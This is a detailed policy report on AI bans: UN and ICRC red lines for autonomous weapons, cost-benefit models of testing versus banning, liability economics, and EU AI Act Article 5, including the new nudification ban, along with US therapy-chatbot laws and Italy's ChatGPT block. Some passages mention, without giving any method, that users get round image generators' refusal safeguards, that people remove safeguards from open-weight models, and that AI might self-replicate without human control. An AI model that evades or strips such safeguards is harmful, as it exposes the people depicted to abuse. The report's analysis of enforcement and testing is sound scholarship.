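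International texts already contain some red lines, mostly based on the idea that certain uses are wrong even when they work. UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics rejects social scoring and mass surveillance. A United Nations resolution calls on states to stop using AI systems that are "impossible to operate in compliance with international human rights law". Neither text is binding, and under the resolution each government decides which of its own systems fit that description. The Council of Europe's AI treaty calls on countries to consider whether they need bans but doesn't name any.

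The Global Call for AI Red Lines seeks a firmer commitment, asking governments to agree on red lines, with ways of enforcing them, by the end of 2026. More than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state, signed it in September 2025. The red lines it suggests range from a ban on mass surveillance to a ban on AI that copies itself without human control, so they rest on several of the grounds above. By early December 2026, after more than ten years of discussion, governments had failed to agree even to negotiate binding rules on autonomous weapons.

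### Autonomous weapons and the Red Cross position

An autonomous weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets without human intervention. The EU AI Act exempts military systems, so any general rule would have to come from elsewhere. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, has proposed since 2021 that states ban some of these weapons and restrict the others:

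| Kind of autonomous weapon | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| Its users cannot adequately understand, predict or explain its effects | Ban |
| Its makers designed it to attack people, or its users employ it that way | Ban |
| Any other, such as a ship's defence against incoming missiles | Limits on targets, area, duration and setting, with a person able to intervene |

The reason for banning unpredictable weapons is that nobody can establish in advance how they will behave. That ban would cover a weapon that keeps learning after its tests and changes what it treats as a target. The objection to weapons aimed at people is that a machine would decide who dies, so a ban on them would apply even to a weapon that never made a mistake. The ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), a post on its law blog on 3 December, makes this objection in its title and calls for a specific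 ban on anti-personnel systems.

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that a machine might follow the laws of war better than a frightened soldier. If he is right, a ban on autonomous weapons could lead to more civilian deaths. Supporters of a ban can answer that they object to a machine deciding to kill, however rarely it makes mistakes, but they then have to accept any additional civilian deaths that result from the ban.

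The distinction between people and objects is also blurred, because a weapon that attacks tanks kills their crews. The ICRC would restrict such a weapon but not ban it. States accepted a similar compromise in the 1997 treaty that bans anti-personnel mines but not anti-vehicle mines. The compromise is easier to defend on practical grounds than on principle, because a tank is nearly always a military target, while a person in a field may be a soldier, a farmer or someone trying to surrender.

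In November 2026, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva to decide whether to negotiate rules of this kind. The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block a decision. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia said existing law was enough.

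Løvold, who wanted a treaty, describes the last night of talks in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). At about two in the morning on Saturday 21 November, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions", the same combination the ICRC wants. Russia reportedly objected to both. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the draft no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

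A group of government experts will draft a text in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide afterwards whether it should be binding. The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this a significant step forward. The ICRC said it regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. Any binding protocol will need consensus, so the United States or Russia could block it again. States that want a treaty sooner could negotiate one outside the convention, as they did for anti-personnel mines. The United States and Russia never joined the mine treaty and would probably stay out of this one.

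## Weighing a wrong ban against a wrong approval

Unless an objection to a system applies however well it works, lawmakers have to decide whether to ban it without knowing whether it is safe. They can wrongly approve a system that goes on to hurt people, or wrongly ban a safe one and lose whatever good it would have done. Victims of a wrong approval can complain to newspapers and courts, but a patient whose illness a banned diagnostic tool would have caught never learns that the ban harmed her. Officials who fear blame therefore have a reason to ban too much, while companies with systems to sell push for approval.

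Timing poses the same dilemma. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on governing very powerful AI, warns that a government may stifle innovation or lock in bad rules if it acts too early, and may lose its chance to act if it waits too long.

### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that one in ten systems of some kind is unsafe, and that a safe system benefits society by 100 units while an unsafe one harms it by 2,000. If an authority approves them all, the average net benefit per system is 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 2,000 = −110. A ban yields 0, so it is better than approving everything, even though nine in ten systems are safe.

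Now suppose the authority can test each system for 5 and release only those that pass. The result depends on the test:

| Policy | Gain from safe systems | Loss from unsafe systems | Cost of testing | Total per system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release everything | 90 | −200 | 0 | −110 |
| Ban everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Test that is right 90% of the time on both kinds | 81 | −20 | −5 | +56 |
| Test that passes 90% of safe systems but catches only half the unsafe ones | 81 | −100 | −5 | −24 |

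Let d be the share of unsafe systems that the test catches. Testing is as good as a ban when 81 − 200(1 − d) − 5 = 0, which gives d = 0.62. If the test catches less than 62% of unsafe systems, the ban is better.

Wrongly rejecting a safe system matters much less here. A test that catches 90% of the unsafe systems could reject 72% of the safe ones and still do as well as a ban, because a wrong approval is twenty times as bad as a wrong ban.

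A test's value depends on how far a pass should change the authority's mind. With these numbers, a system is worth releasing only if the chance that it is unsafe is below 1 in 21, or about 4.8%. Passing the better test lowers that chance from 10% to 1.2%, but passing the worse one lowers it only to 5.8%. A test that passed 90% of safe and unsafe systems alike would lose 104 per system.

For most AI tests, nobody knows the detection rate, because an unsafe system that passes looks like a safe one until it does harm. An authority could estimate the rate by planting known faults in systems and counting how many the test finds. The next table shows how many planted faults the test must find in a row to establish with 95% confidence that using the test is better than a ban.

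| Cost of an unsafe system | Break-even detection rate | Planted faults caught in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 62% | 7 |
| 20,000 | 96.2% | 78 |
| 200,000 | 99.62% | 787 |

These figures are optimistic, since the faults that testers think of planting are probably easier to find than the ones nobody has thought of.

The example also assumes that an unsafe system does all its damage before anyone stops it. If the authority could withdraw it after damage of only 200, releasing everything would yield +70. The better test would raise this only to +74, and the worse one would lower it to +66. Being able to withdraw an unsafe system early can therefore be worth more than a test.

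### When liability can replace regulation

A company that must pay for all the harm its product does has its own reason to keep an unsafe product off the market. If that reason is strong enough, the authority may need neither a test nor a ban. The economist Steven Shavell sets out when this works in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983), which compares liability with regulation on four points: who knows more about the risk, whether whoever causes the harm can pay for it, whether anyone will sue, and what each method costs to run.

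AI developers usually know more about their systems than officials do. The vendor of the applicant-ranking software can look at its data and past errors, which an official would have to request. That favours liability, which lets the better-informed party choose the precautions. This argument is weaker for a new kind of agent whose risks the developer doesn't understand either.

The threat of having to pay damages deters a company too little when the possible harm exceeds what it can pay. A company with assets of $500 million might face a 1% risk of doing $10 billion of damage. The expected harm is $100 million, but the company can lose only its assets, so its own expected loss is $5 million. It would refuse to spend $6 million on a precaution that removed the whole risk. Economists call such a company "judgment-proof". Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* gives the example of an AI system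 that kills a million people, where damages would bankrupt the developer and exceed any plausible insurance.

Compulsory insurance can help with smaller disasters. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) explains that it has to be compulsory because a company without the assets to pay damages gains nothing by insuring against them.

Many AI victims will also never sue. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that someone whom a system misjudges may never learn why. The 1,950 applicants who hear nothing are in that position. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) describes the standard remedy, which is to divide the damages by the chance that the injurer has to pay. If only one wronged applicant in 50 wins a case and the harm is €10,000, the court would award €500,000. A small vendor might be unable to pay that much, so the remedy worsens the problem of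 vendors who can't pay damages.

Liability has an advantage in running costs because courts act only after harm, whereas an authority has to test safe systems too. But lawsuits are expensive. Shavell cites estimates that the liability system spends a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives.

For the ranker, then, the main weakness of liability is that victims don't know they have a claim. A duty to keep records and explain decisions could partly fix that. For a frontier agent that might cause a disaster, the main weakness is the size of the harm, which no disclosure rule can fix. That strengthens the case for acting before release, but it doesn't show whether to use a ban or a test, since Shavell counts both as regulation. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, found that neither liability nor regulation is always better and that using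 both is generally best, because regulators lack perfect information and companies sometimes escape paying for the harm they cause.

Some legal scholars would rely on the courts much more. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) replies to colleagues who saw liability mainly as a way to fill gaps until governments regulate. A post on the Institute for Law & AI's website argues that liability works even when people disagree widely about how likely and how severe the risks are. Legislators can make developers pay for a disaster without first agreeing on how likely it is.

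### Testing combined with liability

Economists have modelled this question, and one team reached different answers in 2023 and 2026. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles model a single developer that first chooses how novel to make its system. A more novel system is more useful, but its effects on other people are more uncertain. In the first of two periods, the developer can release the system to everyone or try it on a small group. In the second, it can sell the system to everyone or withdraw it. The developer bears only its own share of the harm as one member of society, so without regulation it takes too much risk.

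In this model, developers still design systems that are too risky even when a regulator has power over release. Unlimited liability solves this problem by making the developer's costs match society's. But if the law caps payments at the developer's revenue, liability alone fails too. Even with the cap, the best practical policy is to require a trial and then hold the developer liable. Under this policy nobody needs permission to sell, and the result is close to ideal when trials are cheap.

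The trial matters because it changes what the developer knows when it decides whether to release the system. Suppose, in the example above, that every system earns its developer 100, and that the law takes back at most 100 if the system does harm. Before any trial, the developer expects to make 90, so it releases the system, although society expects to lose 110. If a trial then shows for certain that the system is unsafe, the developer would earn nothing from selling it and suffer a little of the harm itself, so it withdraws the system.

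This depends on the trial revealing the harm perfectly, as the 2023 model assumes. With the test that is right 90% of the time, half of the systems that fail are safe. A developer whose system has failed could still expect to make 50 by selling it, while society would expect to lose 950. So when tests are imperfect and liability is capped, someone needs the power to stop a sale.

In a new version of *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) allow for a trial that leaves some doubt and reach a similar conclusion about capped liability. Their main change is to allow developers to be sincerely more optimistic than everyone else. Suppose a developer thinks that one system in a hundred is unsafe, while society thinks it is one in ten. Even with unlimited liability, the developer expects a gain of 0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 2,000 = 79, so it releases the system.

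This is a problem for LawAI's argument. Under liability, legislators don't have to agree on the risk, but the decision is left to the developer, who may be the person most inclined to dismiss the risk. A tax on the expected harm could correct for the developer's optimism, but the regulator would have to know how optimistic the developer was, and developers would pretend to be more pessimistic than they are to lower their tax. An insurer might do better, since it sets the premium by its own estimate of the risk. However, Guerreiro and colleagues report that major insurers have been trying to exclude AI from corporate policies.

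Their new answer has two stages. If the expected benefits already exceed the expected harm to everyone, the regulator allows full release. Otherwise it requires a trial with a limited number of users, then approves the system or orders its withdrawal. They compare this to Anthropic's Project Glasswing, a voluntary restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026.

The new model starts with a system that somebody has already designed, so it does not address the old objection to approval, that developers will design systems that are too risky. A lawmaker worried about both problems would keep liability alongside approval, as Shavell suggests. Gans is more favourable to liability on its own. In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, he models a choice between two technological paths and finds that liability often does better than restrictions set in advance.

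If nobody can reverse a release, the only options in the 2026 model are to allow it or forbid it. Trials drop out because the model treats a trial as a small public release whose only use is to improve a later decision. Laboratory tests can still inform the first decision, as long as they are safe to run, so the result is not an argument against testing irreversible systems.

### Irreversible harm and the value of waiting

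When a release can't be undone, delay can be justified even if releasing now looks worthwhile. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a whole class of systems is unsafe, and that a safe class brings 100 in benefit while an unsafe one does 500 in harm. Releasing now has an expected value of 90 − 50 = +40. Waiting a year reduces the benefit of a safe class to 90, but if regulators learn by then whether the class is safe, they can release it only if it is, and the expected value is 0.9 × 90 = +81. If nobody learns anything in that year, the expected value of waiting is only +31. This supports a temporary ban, and only when someone will learn more about the systems' safety while it lasts.

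*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies this reasoning to a whole economy. In the model, each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new one may turn out to be disastrous, and some sectors will then be unable to switch back. The damage is proportional to the technology's capability, since a better text generator, for instance, also produces better disinformation. As years pass without a disaster, people become more confident that none is coming.

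With the two technologies equally suited to every sector, a sector should switch when

Q_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O / (ρ − g_O) + (δ − 1)Q_N / (ρ − g_N)]

The left side is the extra output the sector gains now, where Q_N and Q_O are the quality of the new and old technologies. On the right, μ is the current probability that the technology is disastrous, λ is the yearly rate at which the disaster would then strike, and η is the chance of being unable to switch back. The bracket is the long-run loss from being stuck, where δ is the damage as a multiple of the sector's output, g_N and g_O are the corresponding growth rates, and ρ is the rate at which society discounts the future.

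Acemoglu and Lensman start with a 20% probability of disaster, an average wait of 20 years if one is coming, and a 50% chance of being stuck. Damage ranges from one to five times output, the old technology grows at 2% a year, and the discount rate is 4%. Their rule then gives this schedule:

| Years without a disaster | Probability that one is coming | Sectors that should have switched if the new technology grows at 2.6% | The same at 3.8% |
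|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8.4% | 3% | 5% |
| 40 | 3.3% | 78% | 30% |
| 60 | 1.2% | 100% | 100% |

Surprisingly, the model implies that the faster-growing technology should eventually spread more slowly. Its potential damage also grows faster, and a short delay sacrifices little when most of the benefits lie far in the future. But the result is sensitive to the discount rate. At 4%, a unit of yearly damage is multiplied by 71 if the technology grows at 2.6% and by 500 if it grows at 3.8%, because the model divides by the gap between the discount rate and the growth rate. At 5%, the slower-growing technology should reach every sector after about 36 years and the faster one after about 32, so the result reverses in this example. The case for gradual adoption still holds, but lawmakers should not rely on either schedule as a forecast.

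The model also makes a questionable assumption about learning, that people learn equally fast whether every sector uses the technology or none does. That may be true of dangers that researchers can find in a laboratory, but ten years in which nobody used a ranker would show little about whether rankers discriminate. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that early use might help people learn, and that this could justify experiments in a few sectors. Guerreiro and colleagues describe a 2024 model by Gans in which people learn from use, which can justify faster adoption if people can reverse it.

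In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, unregulated companies switch to a new technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. They may also switch in the wrong order. Platforms could profit from filling social media with AI disinformation even though it would be terrible for democracy, so the sector that should wait longest might switch first. A tax tailored to each sector could fix this, but a uniform tax could slow everyone down without changing the order.

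When tailored taxes are impractical, Acemoglu and Lensman suggest barring the technology from the most dangerous sectors until a set date and leaving other sectors unrestricted. They call this a "regulatory sandbox", a term that usually means a supervised trial, but for the barred sectors it is a temporary ban. They prove that some version of this policy always beats no regulation, provided that companies bear less than the full damage. The policy requires the regulator to know roughly which sectors are the most dangerous. Acemoglu and Lensman cite the EU's high-risk list as evidence that this requirement is reasonable, which the list's critics would dispute.

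### Disputes about the arithmetic

People who think a use is wrong even when it works will not accept any price for it, whether 2,000 or 2 million. A lawmaker can respect that view by banning such uses first and doing the calculation only for the rest.

A more practical objection is that nobody knows the probabilities. Acemoglu and Lensman got their 20% by doubling the median answer in a survey of AI experts about existential risk, to allow for lesser disasters. Guerreiro and colleagues note that even Turing Award winners disagree about whether the dangers are serious. In the worked example, though, a good test makes the exact probability less important. The test that is right 90% of the time beats both a ban and unrestricted release if between about 0.8% and 29% of systems are unsafe. For the test that catches only half the unsafe systems, the range is 1.5% to 7.8%.

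This no longer works when a very unlikely outcome is bad enough. Suppose each system in the example also has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe with a loss of 10 million, and no test can detect it. The expected loss of 1,000 per system outweighs every other number, so a ban is the better choice. If the true chance is 1 in a million, the expected loss is only 10 and the good test is better again. No experiment can distinguish those two probabilities in advance, so the result depends mostly on which one is guessed. Very large possible benefits cause the same problem in the opposite direction.

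Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that society is risk-neutral, meaning it would accept any gamble whose average outcome was good. They cite the economist Charles Jones, whose work shows that the degree of risk aversion matters greatly when the possible loss is human extinction. A lawmaker might reasonably accept a gamble with a company's profits but refuse one with the same odds when everyone's survival is at stake.

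Totals also don't show who gains and who loses. The +56 in the example could consist of 81 for vendors and their customers, a loss of 20 for strangers, and a testing bill of 5. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that the government can transfer money between people to reach any distribution it likes. In practice, the government would have to find the losers, and the rejected applicants often don't know they are among them. A ban has uncompensated losers too, including patients who would have benefited from a forbidden medical tool, and they are even harder to find.

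## Writing a ban that can be enforced

Lawmakers writing a ban have to describe the forbidden act, say who must not do it, choose whether to punish intentions or effects, list the exceptions, set a penalty and decide who imposes it. Article 5 of the EU AI Act is a good text to learn from because it now contains ten bans, and the European Commission has published more than 130 pages on how to interpret the first eight.

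### The original bans in Article 5

The first eight bans have applied since 2 February 2025. This table condenses the overview in *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (European Commission, 2025).

| Practice | What limits the ban |
|---|---|
| Manipulating people with subliminal or deceptive techniques | The system must distort behaviour and cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to |
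| Exploiting people's age, disability or social or economic situation | The same |
| Social scoring | The score must lead to bad treatment that is unjustified, disproportionate or based on unrelated data |
| Predicting that a person will commit a crime | The prediction must rest solely on profiling or personality |
| Scraping faces from the internet or CCTV for recognition databases | The scraping must be untargeted |
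| Inferring emotions | Only at work and in education, with medical and safety exceptions |
| Sorting people by biometric data to infer race, politics, religion or sexuality | Labelling lawfully acquired data sets is allowed |
| Live biometric identification by police in public | Exceptions for certain victims, threats and suspects |

The first two bans apply if a system has the objective *or* the effect of distorting behaviour. An authority therefore doesn't have to prove that a company meant to manipulate people, but it does have to show significant harm, or a reasonable likelihood of it, which could be just as hard.

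The ban on predicting crime covers only software that bases its predictions "solely" on personality. Software that helps an officer assess verifiable facts linked to a crime is legal, which gives a vendor a reason to add a few such facts to a product that still relies mostly on personality.

A company could similarly try to get around the word "untargeted" by scraping the faces of one group of people at a time and calling each round targeted. The Commission says that scraping in stages breaks the ban if the end result is the same. But Article 5 does not cover a database that a company built before the ban and no longer expands through untargeted scraping, although data protection law still does. To eliminate existing databases, a ban would have to forbid keeping or using them, as well as building them.

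The verbs also determine who must comply. A ban on "placing on the market" binds the provider, and a ban on "use" binds the deployer. Seven of the eight bans cover both, while the one on live identification covers only use. The bans also bind companies outside the EU if they sell a system there or someone uses its output there.

### Emotion recognition at work, condition by condition

Consider again the vendor whose ranking software reads anxiety from an applicant's face in a video interview. The guidelines divide the ban on inferring emotions into four conditions, and the ban applies only if all four hold:

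1. Someone sells the system, puts it into service for this purpose, or uses it.
2. The system infers emotions.
3. It does so in a workplace or an educational institution.
4. The purpose is neither medical nor safety-related.

The vendor meets the first condition by selling the feature, and the employer by using it. The employer can't defend itself by pointing out that the vendor's contract prohibited this use. A company that sells a general-purpose system able to read emotions, by contrast, may not know where its customers use it. The Commission expects it to forbid the banned use in its terms and to act if it learns that a customer is ignoring them.

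For the second condition, the Commission reads "emotions" broadly enough to include intentions, and a vendor can't avoid the ban by claiming to detect an angry "attitude". Physical states such as pain and tiredness don't count, and neither does observing an expression without inferring an emotion from it. A broadcaster may count how often its newsreaders smile, but a system that labels them happy is inferring an emotion. This leaves room for a product that reports that an applicant frowned 11 times and lets the recruiter conclude that she was anxious. An authority could argue that the product exists to support that conclusion, but its case would be harder to make than if the product itself reported anxiety.

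The Commission also limits the ban to inferences from biometric data, such as a face, a voice or a typing rhythm. Article 5 doesn't mention this limit. The Commission takes it from the Act's definition of an emotion recognition system, to keep the two consistent. The vendor could therefore infer anxiety from the words of an applicant's cover letter, instead of from the video, without breaking the ban. The limit makes sense if the main objection to the software is that the science of reading faces is weak, but not if the objection is that employers shouldn't know how applicants feel.

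The guidelines treat recruitment as part of the workplace, which settles the third condition for the vendor. They do not include customers, so a call centre may use software to detect anger in its customers' voices but not in its employees'. Both are on the same call, so the software has to separate their voices, and an inspector has to check that it does.

The exceptions in the fourth condition are narrow. The medical exception covers only certified medical devices, and the safety exception covers only protecting life and health, not preventing theft. An employer may not monitor office staff for stress or burnout. It may measure the stress of someone operating dangerous machinery, but may not use the results to judge that person's performance.

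The Commission adds one exception that is not in the Act. A call centre may analyse its employees' emotions to train them, provided that the human resources department never sees the results and they do not affect anyone's job. This is probably harmless if the company follows these conditions, but to check, an inspector would have to trace where the results went inside the company.

The Commission argues for reading the bans narrowly, because breaking them carries the Act's highest fines, yet it reads "emotions" and "workplace" broadly. Its guidelines are not binding, and a court could read the bans narrowly or broadly.

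### The ban on nudification systems

A nudification system turns an ordinary photograph into a realistic nude or sexual image of the person in it. These images came to wide attention through Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. After X introduced a picture-editing feature in late December 2025, users made huge numbers of sexualised pictures of women and girls.

According to the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), the Commission considers a new ban only if Article 5 does not already cover the harmful practice and other EU law leaves a gap. *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain* (Seck and Maier, 2026) describes the gap for AI nudification. The Digital Services Act covers platforms where people share the images, but it may not cover a stand-alone app that makes them. Michael McNamara,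 one of the European Parliament's negotiators, told Euronews (2026) that lawmakers saw the amendment as a chance to fill this gap.

The report also shows that the Act's yearly review of its bans contributed little. Most governments the Commission consulted in May 2025 saw no need to add to Article 5, because they had almost no experience of applying it. The Grok scandal began seven months later, and by July 2026 the EU had adopted two new bans, which have applied since 2 December 2026.

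One ban covers realistic images, video and audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexual activity, made without explicit consent. The other covers child sexual abuse material. A new paragraph, 1a, sets out when each party breaks them:

- A provider breaks the ban if producing such material is the system's intended purpose.
- A provider also breaks it if the system makes such material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification, *and* lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards that reliably prevent it and correct misuse.
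- A deployer breaks it only by using a system for the purpose of making such material.

The first limb fits a website that advertises "remove her clothes". The second fits a general image generator sold for making birthday cards and film posters. Someone who uses that generator for birthday cards does nothing wrong, even if its provider should have installed better safeguards. A deployer isn't liable for accidental output either.

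Consent complicates the first limb. The European Union accepts in the amendment's preamble that people may want nude images of themselves, and it requires systems intended for such images to have reliable ways to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person shown. A nudification site could therefore claim to serve only consenting adults, and most of the large sites seem to be preparing that defence. *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that their main response to the law is to make users tick a box or dismiss a warning about consent. A box ticked by the user isn't evidence that the woman in the photograph consented.

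Stronger checks also have drawbacks. Seck and Maier warn that verifying consent could threaten privacy, particularly for sex workers, who might have to give identity documents to a site they have good reason not to trust.

The ban also leaves out many of the images that led to it. It covers exposed genitals, buttocks and female breasts, but not a picture that puts a real woman in a bikini. Seck and Maier point out that many of Grok's images were of this kind. Lawmakers had a reason to draw the line there, since a broader ban could have caught swimwear shops that let customers try on clothes virtually. But a schoolgirl may still be harmed when classmates circulate a fake bikini picture of her.

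The ban may also have a gap for private users. The Act's duties for deployers exclude purely personal activity. The Commission does not count criminal acts as personal, so someone who commits a crime by making an image can't rely on that exclusion. An EU directive that takes effect in 2027 will make it a crime throughout the Union to produce such images and then make them public. But making one and keeping it private may not be a crime in every country. Where it isn't, Article 5 might not apply to the user, though the provider would still be liable.

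### A safety standard inside a ban

The second limb works much more like a safety standard than a ban. Two companies can sell image generators with the same abilities, and only the one with poor safeguards breaks the law. That company can make its generator legal by improving the safeguards. This is close to conditional approval, except that nobody examines the safeguards before the product goes on sale, and the provider doesn't have to file a safety case.

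The preamble lists safeguards that could count as adequate, including removing sexual images from training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and outputs, and acting on reports of abuse. To be adequate, they must match the state of the art, "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of prohibited images, and withstand foreseeable attempts to get round them.

The text sets no number for how much reduction is sufficient. Suppose an image generator receives 10 million requests a day, and one in 1,000 is an attempt to undress a real person. Safeguards that block 99% of these 10,000 let through 100 images a day, and safeguards that block 99.9% let through 10. Article 5 requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the images, which suggests that even 10 a day may be too many, while "sufficiently reduce" might allow 100.

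Seck and Maier made this criticism of the drafts in March 2026. They argued that no safeguard can stop every prohibited image, so lawmakers had to explain which measures would be enough. Otherwise, each provider would decide for itself. They wanted providers to explain how their safeguards worked and how effective they expected the safeguards to be, in enough detail for outside technologists to check. The final preamble partly addresses this by listing measures and referring to the state of the art, but it doesn't require anyone to publish a success rate.

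There are decent reasons to keep the standard flexible. A statute that named particular filters would soon be out of date, and courts already decide in negligence cases whether a company took reasonable care. Whether a system met a fixed rate would also depend heavily on which attempts the testers chose. But a company that could be fined up to 7% of its turnover can reasonably ask the law to explain what "adequate" means.

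The reference to the state of the art creates another difficulty. *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Köver, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Google block requests for nude or sexual images of real people, but that users can get round the blocks. If this is true of every leading generator, a provider could argue that safeguards with this weakness are the state of the art. An authority could reply that the preamble also requires safeguards to work, but publishing a minimum test would be safer. For instance, if testers made 3,000 varied attempts and the system blocked all of them, they could conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 attempts of that kind succeeds. The Commission could set such a threshold in guidelines and tighten it as safeguards improve.

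Testing is awkward because testers have to try to make illegal images. Mantzarlis avoided using a real person's photograph by giving ten sites a photorealistic, AI-generated picture of a woman. None rejected the picture for its content, eight began undressing her without payment, and six showed a nude result for free. This is good evidence that the sites would undress almost anyone, but it doesn't quite prove a breach, because the ban protects identifiable people and the woman did not exist. Mantzarlis suggests a legal safe harbour for testers who use real photographs donated by volunteers. For child sexual abuse material, the preamble refers to defences under national law that can cover testing a system's compliance.

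Open-weight models make the second part harder to apply, because their developers can't monitor or correct what people do with downloaded copies. Köver reports that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch warned against holding these developers liable for every conceivable misuse. Under the new rules, if someone deliberately removes a model's safeguards, the result counts as a new system and that person is responsible for it. That seems fair to the original developer, but the person who is now liable may be anonymous.

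Sites that host modified models also make a ban harder to enforce, because if regulators close an app built on one of these models, somebody else can build another in an afternoon. The Next Web describes an audit of Hugging Face by the research group AI Forensics. People use Hugging Face to share models and run them in small hosted apps called Spaces. Its rules forbid non-consensual sexual images, but only 3% of the audited Spaces moderated their output.

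### Penalties and enforcers

A company that breaks Article 5 can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) explains that for small and medium-sized companies, the limit is whichever is lower. A small nudification site with a turnover of €2 million would therefore risk a fine of at most €140,000, which it might treat as a business expense. The lower cap protects start-ups that break a complicated rule by mistake, but it makes much less sense for a business whose whole product is illegal. Lawmakers could have removed the lower cap for the first limb of the ban and kept it for the second. Criminal law may add other penalties.

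National market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcing, and many countries were slow to appoint them. The deadline was 2 August 2025, but in March 2026 the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) counted only eight of the 27 member states on the Commission's list of national contact points. Köver reports that Germany has given the job to its telecoms regulator, with more than 40 new posts. Austria had still not named an authority when the nudification ban began, according to a press release from its Green party, Grüne (2026). Köver describes the Commission as a coordinator, while WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) includes prohibited practices among the rules the Commission can enforce itself.

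No fine under Article 5 was publicly known by early December 2026. The bans had applied for 22 months by then, but the rules for enforcing them had applied only since 2 August 2026. The lack of known fines does not show that the bans have failed or that everyone has obeyed them.

On the first day of the nudification ban, Mantzarlis could still reach nine of the ten most visited sites from Germany and Italy. The other, which NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) describes as governed by Estonian law, appeared to have gone offline. The ten sites had attracted 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. One day is too short to judge enforcement, but most of these sites did not withdraw voluntarily despite more than four months' notice.

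Regulators may do better by approaching the companies that nudification sites depend on. Mantzarlis found that the sites used services from Cloudflare and Google, and that Meta carried advertisements for the platform behind one of them. The Commission has sent Apple, Google and Meta formal requests for information about how they prevent the spread of these tools. However, Article 5 itself binds providers and deployers of AI systems, not the app stores, web hosts and payment companies that serve them.

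In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) propose changing that by requiring those companies to check their customers. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found links to sexual deepfakes for 50 of them, 46 of them women. For 22 members, the link led to a "gateway" page that put a nudification tool next to the politician's biography or portrait. A gateway page may contain no AI system, so they want the ban to cover such pages explicitly.

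### Therapy chatbots in Illinois and Utah

In 2025, the US state of Utah allowed chatbots that offer therapy, under certain conditions. Illinois banned them a few months later, in August.

| | Illinois | Utah |
|---|---|---|
| Main rule | Nobody may offer therapy to the public through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it | A mental health chatbot must disclose that it is AI, and its supplier may not sell users' health data |
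| What brings a product under the law | It provides or advertises services to diagnose, treat or improve mental health | Its supplier presents it as therapeutic, or a reasonable person would think it is |
| Main exceptions | Religious counselling, peer support, and self-help material that doesn't claim to be therapy | Scripted exercises, and tools that only connect users with a human therapist |
| Maximum penalty | $10,000 per violation | $2,500 per violation |
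| Enforcer | The department that licenses professions | The consumer protection division |

Illinois also limits what human therapists may do with AI. They can use it for paperwork, and for notes if the client agrees to be recorded, but they can't let it talk to clients as a therapist or draw up treatment plans without their review.

Companies can relabel their products to fit the exception for self-help. In September 2025, the Associated Press reported that the makers of Earkick, a mental health app, had stopped using therapeutic terms. Its website now described a chatbot for self-care instead of an "empathetic AI counselor". Another company, Slingshot AI, blocked its therapy app, Ash, in Illinois. Within two months, the law had therefore changed where Ash was available and how Earkick was described. Even the change of description could help users who would otherwise have mistaken the app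 for a therapist.

Utah's test is harder to evade because it also considers what a reasonable person would believe about the product. A company that deleted the word "therapy" from its website but kept a chatbot that behaved like a counsellor could still fall under the law. Utah also encourages suppliers to do more than the minimum by offering a legal defence to those that file a written policy and regularly test their chatbot, aiming to show that it is no riskier for users than a licensed human therapist. This is hard to show because hardly anyone has measured the risks of ordinary therapy in a comparable way.

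Both laws mostly exclude general chatbots such as ChatGPT, even when people use them for emotional support, because their makers don't sell them as therapists. Someone in Illinois who loses access to a specialised app may turn to a general chatbot instead, which may have fewer safeguards for a person in crisis. It is not known whether many people did so, or whether either law reduced harm.

### Blocks on ChatGPT, facial recognition and Grok

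Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT was a data protection order. The regulator told OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, so OpenAI blocked visitors with Italian internet addresses. The service came back four weeks later with new disclosures, an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data.

The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied the effects of Italy's sudden block on ChatGPT in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023). They compared the hourly output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Italian output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Searches for tools that bypass internet blocks rose in Italy, as did the use of Tor, a network that hides where a user is. Many Italians apparently found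 a way round the block within days.

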